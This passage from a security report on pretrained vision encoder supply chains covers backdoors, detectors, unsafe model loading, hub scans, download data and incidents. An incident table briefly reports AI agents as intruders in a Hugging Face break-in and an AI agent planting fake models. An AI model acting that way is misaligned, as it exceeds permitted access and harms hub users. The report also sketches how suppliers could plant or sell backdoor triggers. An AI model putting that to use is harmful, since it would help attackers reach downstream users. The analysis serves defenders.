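where ‖w_p − w_k‖ is the length of the difference between the two classes' weights. But the customer wants to know how far the picture can change, and can't work this out without the encoder's weights. REaaS therefore adds a second API. The customer sends the picture and R, and the provider returns a distance r such that no change to the picture smaller than r can move the embedding by R or more.

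The customer has to trust the provider's calculation of r, and a dishonest provider could return a value that is far too large. The customer could disprove it by finding a small change that moves the embedding too far, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it correct. The provider could also return a swapped embedding, giving the customer a strong certificate for the wrong label. An honest provider with a backdoored encoder can calculate r correctly, but BadEncoder's white square would usually be too large a change for the certificate to cover. REaaS was built to protect customers from people who tamper with pictures, and it does little against a malicious supplier.

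### The attacks the testers already knew

In most of these tests, the researchers download or write the attack, plant the backdoor themselves, and know which encoders or pictures should cause an alarm. One exception is an apparently accidental backdoor that researchers found in a public CLIP model. Even when the tests include attackers who adapt, the people who built the detector play the attacker, and they have little reason to try as hard as a real one. DeDe did worse when another group tested it, which suggests that published detection rates are optimistic even for known attacks. A supplier who invents a new attack can also test it against every public detector before release.

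The table lists the access each method needs. Anyone with the weights can also compute embeddings, so they can use the embedding methods too.

| Method | Access to the supplier's encoder | What else the user needs | What the method does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | A trained classifier and clean pictures | Looks for a small trigger for each of the user's classes |
| MNTD | Embeddings | Hundreds of example encoders, clean and backdoored | Judges whether the encoder resembles the backdoored examples |
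| PatchGuard | Weights, and a suitable network design | A trained classifier | Limits the effect of small patches |
| DECREE | Weights | About 1,000 pictures | Judges whether the encoder has a patch backdoor |
| DeDe | Embeddings | Tens of thousands of pictures | Flags pictures that don't fit their embeddings |
| DEFUSE | Embeddings | An image generator, a trusted encoder and about a million pictures | Flags pictures that don't fit their embeddings |
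| BackdoorIDS | Several embeddings per picture | Nothing | Flags sudden changes as a mask grows |
| Platonic defence | Embeddings | Trusted encoders and public pictures | Flags or repairs embeddings that disagree with the trusted encoders |
| Distillation | Embeddings | Clean pictures and computing power | Replaces the encoder with an imitation |
| Pre-trained Encoder Inference | Answers from a finished product | Query access to candidate encoders | Identifies the encoder inside the product |
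| Comparison with a local copy | Embeddings | A trusted copy of the advertised encoder | Detects substitution in the embeddings checked |
| REaaS | Embeddings and a second API | An honest provider | Certifies that small changes to a picture won't change its label |

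## Files, version records and scans that users can check

Without running a backdoor detector, a user who downloads an encoder can check which files arrived, whether they match the published ones, and whether loading them will run a stranger's code. An API customer receives no files and has to rely mostly on the provider's description of its service.

### Loading a timm encoder step by step

The documentation of timm's loading function, Hugging Face's *Models*, uses a small DINOv2 encoder as an example. To load it, the user writes one line of Python:

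`create_model('vit_small_patch14_dinov2.lvd142m', pretrained=True)`

This line runs no code from the model's repository, because timm, which the user installed earlier, contains the code for every architecture it supports. The user can read timm's source and pin the version by installing a numbered release. Pinning also helps to explain changes in embeddings, since a change that follows an update may come from a bug fix rather than tampering. According to timm's changelog, *PyTorch Image Models* (2026), corrections made in September 2026 can change the outputs of some DINOv3 configurations and of models running at low precision, even though the weights stay the same.

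A configuration specifies which architecture to build and how to prepare the pictures. For models on its own list, timm already has this information. If the user points it to another repository on the hub, it downloads a text file called config.json. This file can only name an architecture that timm knows, so it can't introduce new code. A wrong entry for picture size or colour scaling could still make every embedding worse, but the file is short enough to read.

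The weight file comes from timm's account on Hugging Face. Users can't learn anything useful by reading its millions of numbers, but they can hash the file and compare the result with the SHA-256 hash on the hub. For example, the page for davanstrien's small test encoder, *test-timm / model.safetensors*, shows the hash of a 16.9 MB file. A match shows that the two files are identical, but they could still be malicious.

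Hugging Face keeps each repository in Git, which records every change as a commit with its own hash. A user who requests the revision by the branch name "main" gets the newest commit, so the same line of Python may fetch different weights next month. A full 40-character commit hash always refers to the same files. This includes large weight files, because Git replaces each one with a small pointer that contains the file's SHA-256 hash.

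Hugging Face's download code (*Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*) recognises full commit hashes, but the documentation for timm's create_model lists no revision parameter. To pin a version, the user can give the full repository name followed by @ and the commit hash, or download the file at that commit separately and give timm its location. Anyone who copies the example unchanged gets the newest version.

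Like a matching hash, pinning protects the user only against later changes to the files.

### Weight files that can run code

PyTorch, the framework timm uses, traditionally saves weights with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call functions on the user's machine. Loading a malicious file can therefore run harmful code before the encoder processes any images.

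PyTorch also has a restricted mode, weights_only=True, which accepts only arrays of numbers and simple values. The maintainer of timm made this the default for all loading in March 2026 and strengthened the handling of pickle files again in July.

Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions to run. The file starts with a list of the arrays' names, shapes and positions, and the rest is raw numbers. Some encoders did not have a safetensors copy at first. Hugging Face's *PyTorch Image Models* page, which lists the timm account's activity, shows requests to add them for three LeViT encoders.

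A safetensors file can hold a BadEncoder backdoor as easily as a pickle file can, because the backdoor consists only of changed weights. The format prevents malicious code from running on the user's computer when the file is loaded, but it does not keep the backdoor from affecting the user's classifier.

Avoiding pickle doesn't always protect the computer either. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) studied five frameworks and five model hubs. They found six previously unknown flaws in Keras (another framework that can run image encoders) and Skops (a library for saving simpler models). Each flaw let a malicious file run code when it was loaded.

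The main formats of Keras and Skops describe a model in text instead of storing it as a pickle. The loading program turns parts of this description into Python objects and function calls, and its checks on them were incomplete. Two of the six flaws came from support for older formats. In one, Keras silently ignored the setting safe_mode=True when it loaded a file in such a format.

The developers have fixed all six flaws. Flaws in the loading code of Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, were also made public in 2026. Users therefore need to update their libraries, which conflicts with pinning an old release. A sensible compromise is to pin both the library and the weights, but update the library when a security fix comes out and then compare some reference embeddings from before and after the update.

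### Code that comes with the model

Custom code that a user allows with `trust_remote_code=True` runs with the user's permissions. It could steal files or add a backdoor that no check of the weights would find.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counts the repositories with custom loading code on five hubs and examines how each hub handles that code.

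| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Screening of uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | Automatic scans |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | No automatic scans documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | No automatic scans documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review submissions |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | No automatic scans documented |

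About 64% of the Hugging Face models with custom code generate text, while 13% are labeled "feature extraction", which covers encoders for both text and images. OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub are far smaller, but many of their models are for vision. None of the five hubs isolates custom code from the rest of the user's computer when a model is loaded.

Siddiq and colleagues then examined the 67,009 Python files that could run during loading, using four automatic tools. Bandit, which looks for risky programming habits, flagged 7.70% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings were assert statements, a common way to check for errors. YARA, which searches for signs of malware, flagged 6.98% of the repositories, but over 80% of its matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format. These rates are poor estimates of the share of repositories that are malicious.

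Bandit reports an unsafe download when code fetches something from Hugging Face without fixing the revision, and it found 3,803 of these in the repositories' own code. A user can therefore pin a repository and still get files that change, because the repository's code may download the newest version of something else.

Unlike weights, custom code is readable, so a user can inspect it and then pin that version. But some developers don't realise they need to. Siddiq and colleagues analysed 612 online discussions and found that some people thought trust_remote_code only allowed the library to load metadata, while others confused it with choosing a revision.

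### What the hub's scans look for

Hugging Face scans every upload with several tools. ClamAV looks for ordinary malware, PickleScan looks for suspicious calls in pickle files, and TruffleHog looks for passwords and keys uploaded by mistake. The hub also uses commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog.

These tools look for ways that a file could attack a computer or leak secrets. They don't test whether a white square makes the encoder give a stop sign the embedding of a priority-road sign. They would find nothing in a BadEncoder file in safetensors format, because it has the same structure as the clean file and differs only in its weights. Protect AI does look for some backdoors in a network's architecture, such as unusual operations that change the output, but this check doesn't test the learned weights.

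Scanners can also miss attacks and flag harmless files. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished scanning the sixth. Both "Safe" files used the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, so a "Safe" label may mean only that no scanner could read the file. The hub also labelled two harmless Keras files "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold code.

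Such labels seem to influence users. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable using a hub with security scanners. The average comfort rating also rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when Keras's safe_mode was on, although Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on the setting as a security boundary. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the exact numbers may not hold for users in general.

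Warnings don't always stop people from using a model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) looked for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in code from 5,040 GitHub repositories. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 Spaces, which are applications that Hugging Face hosts.

These numbers measure exposure, not successful attacks. The most frequently referenced model was one Hugging Face uses for automated tests. A project that names a flagged repository may load a safe file from it or never run the code.

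Problems can also spread when people fine-tune a flagged model and publish the result. One flagged text classifier had 24 fine-tuned versions, and only four of them had moved to safetensors. The flagged model with the most fine-tuned versions was YOLO11, an object detector with 100. Someone who scans only the model they download may not learn that its parent was flagged.

### Signatures and training data

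Model signing can show who vouched for a file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and the user checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces the weights and the hash displayed beside them can't sign the new file without the private key. Signing also helps against impersonators, as long as the user knows whose key to expect. It doesn't protect against a malicious publisher, who can sign a backdoored encoder.

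Few users seem to check where a model comes from. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories that used flagged models, and none of the recurring coding patterns they found included a check of the model's origin. The result probably understates how careful users are in general, because everyone in the sample was using a flagged model. The method would also miss a check that appeared in only one or two projects.

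As a partial substitute for model signing, Hugging Face marks some commits "verified", including the one that added the test encoder mentioned above. The badge shows that the commit has a valid signature, which helps to establish whose account made the change. A similar badge beside an organisation's name confirms the organisation's identity. Neither badge means that anyone has audited the model.

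Information about training data could help an investigator look for poisoned pictures, but it is becoming less common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,875 popular models that accounted for 49.6% of all downloads from Hugging Face. Models whose publishers disclosed available training data made up 79.3% of the sample's downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

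The sample covers models of all kinds, and those that produce image embeddings accounted for only 6.6% of downloads in 2025, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that publishers of image encoders became more secretive. Part of the fall may have happened because people started downloading different kinds of models.

Even a published dataset would be weak evidence that an encoder is clean, because a malicious supplier could leave the poisoned pictures out of the published copy. Checking for this would require retraining the encoder, which is expensive and would probably not produce exactly the same weights. Often the supplier publishes no dataset. In the example at the start of this section, "lvd142m" refers to a collection of 142 million pictures that Meta used to train DINOv2 but did not release with it.

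### What an API provider's documents establish

API customers avoid one serious risk, because the list of numbers they receive can't run code on their machines as a malicious pickle file can. But they also lose nearly all the checks described so far and must rely mainly on the provider's documentation, which may include version names, retirement notices, a retention policy and security audit results.

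An embedding API's version name identifies the encoder the provider claims to run. Unlike a commit hash, the name isn't calculated from the weights, so the provider can change the encoder without changing the name. The customer can request the same version every time, but can test the provider's claim only by comparing embeddings.

Providers announce when a version will stop working. Embeddings from different encoders usually aren't comparable, so a customer who moves to a new version has to embed all stored pictures again and retrain the classifier. The customer also can't use the old reference embeddings to check the new version. This would be a good time for a malicious provider to introduce a backdoored encoder, because customers expect every embedding to change. Someone who downloaded the weights can keep using them for as long as the software runs.

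In a retention policy, the provider states how long it keeps customers' pictures. This matters for privacy, but customers can't confirm that the provider has deleted anything. Deletion also wouldn't prevent the provider from swapping embeddings, because it can examine each picture as it arrives and needs to keep only one embedding of the target class, not the photograph.

Security audits are stronger evidence because someone outside the company examines how it works. For a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor assesses controls such as who can change the software and whether changes are recorded. ISO 27001 certification covers how a company manages information security more generally. Good controls make an attack harder for an intruder or a single dishonest employee, but they are less reassuring if the company's managers are involved in the attack. These audits also don't normally test an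 encoder for backdoors.

None of these documents proves which weights produced a particular embedding. To prove this, the provider would have to offer technical evidence for each request, such as the recorded computations and protected hardware proposed in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. Without it, customers have only the provider's claims and what they can learn from the embeddings.

| Check | Downloaded encoder | Embedding API | What a pass establishes |
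|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's identity | Account name and badge | Contract and company records | Who is offering the encoder, but not necessarily who trained it |
| Version | Full commit hash | Version name | Download: the files are a fixed version. API: the provider claims to run that version |
| Integrity | SHA-256 hash from a trusted source | Repeated reference images | Download: the file is unchanged. API: the encoder behaves the same on those images |
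| File format | Safetensors, or pickle in restricted mode | Not needed | Loading the weights should not run the supplier's code |
| Custom code | User can read and pin it | Customer can't see it | The user found nothing malicious in that version of the code |
| Malware scan | Hub's labels | No model file to scan | The scanners found no threat they recognise |
| Model signature | Possible if the publisher signs | Possible only with extra technical evidence | The holder of a particular key vouched for the weights |
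| Training data | Publisher's description or dataset | Provider's description, if any | What the supplier says it used |
| Retention of pictures | Not needed if the encoder runs locally | Provider's policy | What the provider promises to delete |
| Security audit | Hub badges don't certify one | Auditor's report or certificate | The company had certain controls when the auditor examined them |
| Backdoor detector | Can use weights and embeddings | Can use embeddings only | The detector found none of the backdoors it can recognise |

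## Download data and surveys on who supplies vision encoders

Fu and colleagues wrote that real applications usually rely on encoders from a few reputable technology companies, but they gave no figures. Hugging Face's download counts are a partial check because they cover only models downloaded from that hub, and embedding APIs have no comparable public counts.

### Which suppliers get the vision downloads

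*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (Bourdois, 2025) gives lifetime download counts for the hub's 50 largest suppliers, collected on 1 October 2025. Bourdois merged accounts that belong to the same organisation, so Google's four accounts count as one supplier. The 50 suppliers had 36.5 billion downloads, about 80% of the hub's total. Text models made up 58.1% of those downloads and computer vision models 21.2%, or about 7.7 billion. The table shows the main vision tasks, with download numbers calculated from the shares.

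| Vision task | Share of the top 50's downloads | Approximate downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 11.1% | 4.0 billion |
| Matching pictures to sentences (CLIP and its derivatives) | 6.4% | 2.3 billion |
| Image feature extraction | 1.8% | 660 million |
| Object detection | 0.9% | 330 million |
| Segmentation | 0.5% | 180 million |

CLIP was the most downloaded vision model. Many image encoders are in the classification row rather than the feature-extraction row, because a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes is an encoder with one more layer on top. Some people download it to label pictures, while others remove the last layer and keep the encoder, and the hub's download counts can't be split by use.

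Large companies dominate the top of the list, with Google, Meta, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Microsoft all among the seven largest suppliers. But American suppliers had only 46.6% of vision downloads, compared with a majority in every other category. Some of the biggest vision suppliers are also obscure. Falcons.ai, which publishes a filter for sexual images, ranks tenth, and an individual called dima806, known mainly for a model that estimates people's ages from their faces, ranks fourteenth. Fu and colleagues' claim therefore fairly describes CLIP and DINOv2 users, but not everyone who downloads a vision model.

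A newcomer has little chance of joining this list quickly. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), which covers 2.96 million public models. About 86% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of those 25 dated from 2022. A backdoored encoder uploaded under an unknown name would probably attract almost no users, unless the uploader could bring them in some other way.

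Downloads are very unevenly distributed across models, but less so than one often-repeated figure implies. Hugging Face (2026) wrote in its spring report that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues' study gives the same percentage for 2,875 models, chosen by taking the 200 most downloaded in each week over five years. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman found that the top 100 models had 53.4% of the downloads among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026.

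### What a download count measures

As Friedman explains, Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for certain files, such as a model's configuration file. These include HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without transferring it, so a counted download doesn't always mean that someone downloaded the model. The count can also include requests from automated systems and repeat requests from the same user.

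A company that runs an image filter on 500 servers could add 15,000 downloads a month if each server checks the hub for a new version when it restarts every night. Another company might add only one download by fetching an encoder once and building it into a phone app with ten million users. The hub also uses different files to count downloads for different software libraries, so comparing the counts for timm's copy of an encoder and another library's copy is risky.

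Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, so they could correct for some of this. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Their total was 2.2 billion downloads, about a twentieth of Bourdois's 45.4 billion. The two counts don't cover exactly the same period, but repeated requests from the same users probably explain most of the difference.

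Even the corrected counts included many downloads of old models that hardly anyone seemed to use. Automated tests cause some of these downloads. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads an old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers' tests run. Longpre and colleagues therefore added a second filter, which counts only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time.

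With this filter, the large version of CLIP still had 2.1% of all downloads from 2020 to 2025, making it the fourth most downloaded model. The timm account had 2.3% and ranked ninth among developers. CLIP and timm are near the top in both the raw and the filtered counts, so their popularity is unlikely to be just a product of automated testing.

But the filter is probably too strict for image encoders. Longpre and colleagues reason that a better or more efficient model usually appears within a year, but someone with a million stored CLIP embeddings would have to embed every picture again to switch to it. The filter discards this person's downloads along with those from automated tests.

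It also favours new copies of old models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one of the ten most downloaded was a version of CLIP converted to ONNX, a format that many programs can run. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, so the count excluded downloads of the original but included those of the new copy. Longpre and colleagues list the copy's publisher as an online organisation, not OpenAI, which makes this one example of users getting a famous encoder from a republisher.

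Automated downloads make it harder to count users, and they would also give an intruder a quick way to distribute a tampered encoder. If 500 servers fetch the newest version of a model every night, an intruder who replaces the file could reach all of them within a day, before anyone at the company has looked at the change. Pinning a version, as described earlier, prevents this.

Coding agents may also be starting to choose models for people. Hugging Face tracks agents that search the hub. According to The AI Wire, Claude Code's share of agent traffic fell from 67.8% in April 2026 to 6.4% in May, then rose to 44.4% by July. These figures don't show how much of the hub's total traffic comes from agents. An agent that picks an encoder by name or popularity could be an easy target for an impersonator, especially if the developer never checks which account the encoder came from.

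### Encoders inside larger models

Bourdois counted about 4 million vision downloads from Chinese suppliers, or roughly one in 1,900. This is surprisingly few given how popular Chinese models are overall. Hugging Face puts their share at 41% of downloads over the year before its spring report, and Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) put it at over 45% of 2025 downloads of recently released models.

Part of the explanation is that Hugging Face isn't accessible in China, as Bourdois points out, so the count misses users of Chinese hubs such as ModelScope. The other part is that the count uses the task label on each model's page, which puts models that take a picture and a question and return text under "multimodal", not "computer vision". Alibaba's Qwen vision-language models are therefore counted as "multimodal", although each one contains an image encoder.

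It can be hard to tell who supplied an encoder that comes inside a larger model. Alibaba made the encoder in Qwen3-VL by further training Google's SigLIP2, so anyone who downloads Qwen3-VL gets an encoder that both companies trained, but the hub doesn't count this as a download of SigLIP2. Similarly, LLaVA contains OpenAI's CLIP, but downloading a version of LLaVA from llava-hf, an account run by Hugging Face, adds to Hugging Face's total and not to CLIP's.

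Encoders that reach users this way may now be a large part of the total. All multimodal models made up 3.3% of lifetime downloads in Bourdois's count. In Friedman's July 2026 snapshot, models that turn images into text made up 10.1% of 2.81 billion downloads in 30 days, or about 280 million. The two samples are too different to calculate a growth rate, but downloads of vision-language models far outnumber the 4 million Chinese "vision" downloads.

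Republishing can also hide an encoder's Chinese origin. EVA, the encoder in MiniGPT-4, comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), but timm also distributes it, and Bourdois's method credits Hugging Face with downloads from timm. BAAI is the most downloaded Chinese supplier on the list, mainly because of its text encoders.

Researchers can reasonably credit a modified model to its original publisher, which shows who trained the network, or to its uploader, which shows who controls the file. Longpre and colleagues use both methods, and the choice may partly explain why estimates of China's share differ so much. When they credited the uploader, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and users with no listed affiliation had 33.8%.

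A user worried about backdoors needs to know both who originally published a model and who uploaded it, because either party could have added a backdoor. They are often different. The AI Wire reports that the hub had 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, and that Qwen had published only 54 of them. The converted models are mostly language models, but users of image encoders similarly need conversions between file formats.

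### The leading encoders and where users get them

The table lists the encoders that appear most often in the studies and experiments discussed so far, along with some closely related ones. No study gives separate download figures for SigLIP, DINOv2 or DINOv3, so it is unclear how their downloads compare with CLIP's.

| Encoder | Original publisher | Other sources | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
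| CLIP | OpenAI | timm; ONNX conversions; LLaVA and other vision-language models | Most downloaded vision model in October 2025; its large version had 2.1% of filtered downloads |
| Reproductions of CLIP | LAION, a non-profit organisation | timm | LAION was the 19th largest supplier, mainly because of these models |
| SigLIP and SigLIP2 | Google | timm; Qwen3-VL, after further training | No separate figure |
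| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | Meta | timm; kerasformers; Azure's catalogue (DINOv2) | No separate figure |
| EVA | BAAI | timm; MiniGPT-4 | No separate figure |
| ImageNet classifiers, such as ResNet and MobileNetV3 | Google, Meta, timm's maintainer and others | timm | timm had 52.4% of Hugging Face's own downloads and 2.3% of filtered downloads |
| FashionCLIP | Patrick John Chia, who adapted CLIP for clothing | Conversions by other users | Its publisher was the 46th largest supplier, mainly because of this model |

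An encoder's name can mislead users about who trained it. Microsoft researchers designed ResNet, but timm's maintainer trained many of the ResNet weights that people download from timm. A user who trusts these weights because Microsoft researchers designed ResNet is relying on timm. The weights could contain a backdoor even if the published design is sound.

LAION's models have the same design as CLIP and do the same job, but LAION trained them from scratch on its own collection of web pictures, so comparing their weights with OpenAI's would show nothing useful. A user who chooses them to avoid depending on OpenAI depends instead on LAION and on whoever put the pictures on the web.

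### timm as a trusted republisher

Ross Wightman started timm as an independent project, and Hugging Face later took it over. The library lets users load encoders from dozens of organisations with the same few lines of Python. According to Bourdois, the timm account received 52.4% of all downloads from Hugging Face's own accounts.

Someone who uses timm to load DINOv3 depends on Meta, which trained the encoder, on timm's maintainers, who converted the weights and wrote the code that runs them, and on Hugging Face, which stores the files. A dishonest insider at timm could replace the weights or change the code without having to persuade anyone to try an unfamiliar supplier. The insider could also reach users of Meta, Google and OpenAI encoders at once, which an insider at one of those companies couldn't do.

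There is no sign that anyone at timm has done this, and it would be hard to hide in the code for long, because the code and its history are public. Tampered weights would be less obvious. For an encoder such as DINOv2, anyone can download Meta's original, repeat timm's conversion and compare the results. If one person does this and publishes the result, every timm user benefits. This check isn't possible for the weights timm's maintainer trained, because there is no earlier version to compare them with.

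The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. The AI Wire reports that Nvidia and AMD each released more than 200 models on the hub in 2026, more than anyone else. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will publish its own models, republish models through timm, and own the hub, including the scans that are supposed to catch malicious uploads.

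An attack by Nvidia itself is still unlikely, since it sells tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips each quarter and would be risking a great deal for very little. The purchase matters more for the risk from intruders and insiders, because one company's employees and security will protect more of the supply chain, and a serious failure there could do more damage. But Nvidia has far more money to spend on security than Hugging Face had.

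Users who have pinned a version are unaffected as long as the repository stays online, but those who always load the newest version will get whatever the new owner or its staff publish.

### Falcons.ai and its image filter

Falcons.ai is a much better example of a little-known supplier whose work is widely downloaded. Its account, Falconsai, had about 350 followers when Bourdois counted, but its nsfw_image_detection model was the seventh most downloaded on the whole hub and accounted for 99% of the company's downloads.

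The model is a Google vision transformer that Falcons.ai fine-tuned to sort pictures into "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work, mainly sexual images). It is a finished classifier, not just an encoder, so a website can use it to screen uploads without training anything.

Nobody seems to know who is using the model so heavily. When a reader expressed surprise at the ranking, Bourdois replied that he didn't know either. The download count could reflect thousands of websites that depend on the model, or a few companies whose servers request it constantly.

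A filter like this would suit a malicious supplier unusually well. Its publisher knows the task and classes in advance, whereas someone who uploads a backdoored encoder usually has to guess which ones its users will choose. People who post banned images want the filter to label those images "normal", so the supplier could sell them the trigger. They can add it to the image file themselves, so it doesn't have to survive a camera or a change of lighting.

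Still, people who want to get past the filter could use its public weights to compute adversarial examples instead of relying on a backdoor. A backdoor would save them that work and might survive resizing better if the attacker trained it to. But only the supplier or someone with access to its account could plant one, and nothing suggests that Falcons.ai has done so.

Popularity can attract more users even when they know little about the supplier. Analytics Vidhya's *Top 10 Downloaded Open-Source Models on HuggingFace* (2025), an article for people learning data science, lists models selected by total downloads and permissive licences. It includes the Falcons.ai filter, with a warning that the filter may have usage restrictions. Readers might reasonably take inclusion as a recommendation, which gives a malicious supplier a reason to inflate its download count. This is technically easy when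 the hub counts automated requests.

Popular but inactive accounts are another weak point. Individuals made up 16 of the 50 largest suppliers in Bourdois's count, and 10 of the 16 published no new models in 2025, though their older models still get many downloads. An intruder who took over one of these accounts would reach its existing users, and an owner who hadn't used it for years might not notice a changed file for some time.

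### Companies that sell image embeddings

Most companies that sell image embeddings are large or well funded, and companies like Falcons.ai are hard to find among them. The table shows some of the main services available by the end of 2025. Public weights matter because they let a customer run a local copy of the model and compare its embeddings with the service's.

| Company | Service or model | Public weights |
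|---|---|---|
| Google | Multimodal embeddings on Vertex AI | No |
| Amazon | Titan Multimodal Embeddings and Nova Multimodal Embeddings on Bedrock | No |
| Microsoft | Multimodal embeddings in Azure AI Vision | No |
| Cohere | Embed 4 | No |
| Voyage AI | voyage-multimodal-3 | No |
| Jina AI | jina-clip-v2 and jina-embeddings-v4 | Yes |

Clarifai, whose encoder Liu and colleagues copied, also sold image embeddings. OpenAI is missing from the table because its embedding API accepted only text, although its CLIP weights are free to download.

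Except for Jina AI's customers, these users can't run the advertised encoder themselves, so they have to rely on weaker checks, such as saving reference embeddings.

API customers can also get a new supplier when another company buys theirs. MongoDB bought Voyage AI in early 2025, and Elastic announced in October that it was acquiring Jina AI. A customer who had investigated the original company would have to investigate the buyer too.

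There is no public ranking of these services by use. The AI Wire notes that Hugging Face's report doesn't cover API usage or private deployments. Language models aren't a reliable guide to the size of the market either, because most vision models are much smaller. Bourdois found that most vision downloads were of models with fewer than 100 million parameters, while CLIP models mostly had between 100 and 500 million. Many companies can run encoders of that size on hardware they already have, so they have less need to pay for an API.

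### How practitioners choose models

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The Japanese news site @IT gives the detailed results in *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026). Among developers adding AI features to applications, 79% used open models, which they could download, and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, so an organisation may face the risks of both downloaded weights and APIs.

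About 51% of teams using open models had reached production, compared with 63% of teams using closed models. The gap was widest at large companies, where the figures were 57% and 73%. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla attributes the gap mainly to operational tools and trust, not model quality.

That explanation doesn't fit all of the survey's results. Mozilla compared developers who had given up on open models with those who still used them. Complaints about poor performance differed most between the two groups (12 percentage points), followed by complaints about integration with existing systems (11 points) and maintenance (10 points). The survey also covers AI models in general. Developers who prefer a closed chatbot might well prefer an open image encoder, since the best-known encoders are free and easy to run.

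Interviews give a better idea of how people choose a model. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry*, Jiang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners who used models from the hub. The researchers identified provenance, reproducibility and portability as useful things to know about a model. They also found difficulties, which included missing information, performance below the publisher's claims, and security risks.

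Twelve interviews can show what people consider, but not how common each consideration is. People may also describe a more careful process than they follow. Nguyen and colleagues examined code instead and found no recurring pattern that checked a model's origin, although their sample covered only users of flagged models. People may also consider provenance once, when they choose a model, without building a check into the program.

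A supplier could exploit this gap. Someone who recognises Meta's name on a model page and copies the example code has considered provenance, but may not notice that the account belongs to a republisher or that the code always fetches the newest version. Some respondents to Digregorio and colleagues' survey may have taken another shortcut and left the checking to the hub.

### Which attacks worry practitioners

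*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. The organisations were most worried about data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. Most lacked the tools to protect their systems. The interviews took place before BadEncoder and before Hugging Face became the main source of image encoders, so they are a poor guide to what a company would say today.

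Grosse and colleagues (2024) surveyed a larger group, 271 people who use AI in industry, for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They used the survey to check whether the conditions required for six of the attacks researchers study most exist in practice. They found that all six threats could apply to real systems, but that researchers often give the attacker information that would be hard to obtain.

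This criticism applies to some attacks on image encoders more than others. A republisher could easily get what BadEncoder's attacker needs, but Jin and colleagues' dormant backdoor requires a good guess at the user's data. An embedding API provider receives the customer's pictures by default, so it is realistic to assume that this attacker knows the data.

Neither study included questions specifically about image encoders or compared a malicious hub publisher with a malicious API provider. People who answer security surveys may also know more about the subject than most developers. A survey would be more useful if researchers asked users of a particular product which account supplied its encoder, which version they run and who approved it, then checked the answers against the code.

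## Incident reports and faults found in released models

Criminals upload malicious models to Hugging Face, and security companies publish reports when they find them. In the 2025 and 2026 attacks described here, the harm came from code or instructions distributed with a model or dataset, not from altered weights.

| Case | Who acted, and from which position | Where the harm lay | Reported reach | Who found it |
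|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two PyTorch models, reported February 2025 | Unknown publisher, possibly testing a method | Pickle files | Not reported | ReversingLabs, after more than eight months |
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Unknown impersonator | Loading script | About 244,000 downloads, probably inflated | HiddenLayer |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's AI agents, as intruders | Code run through a malicious dataset | Internal systems and five customers' datasets | Hugging Face |
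| Fake Qwen2 models, September and October 2026 | Someone after money, posing as a republisher | Custom Python code | Over 32,000 downloads | Pluto Security |
| Fake Llama and Mistral models, November 2026 | An AI agent directed by an unknown person, posing as a republisher | Custom Python code and pickle files | No known victims | JFrog |
| Five "uncensored" language models, November 2026 | Two new accounts, posing as republishers | Chat templates and a program appended to the weight file | 2,807 downloads | malspark |

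### Programs disguised as models

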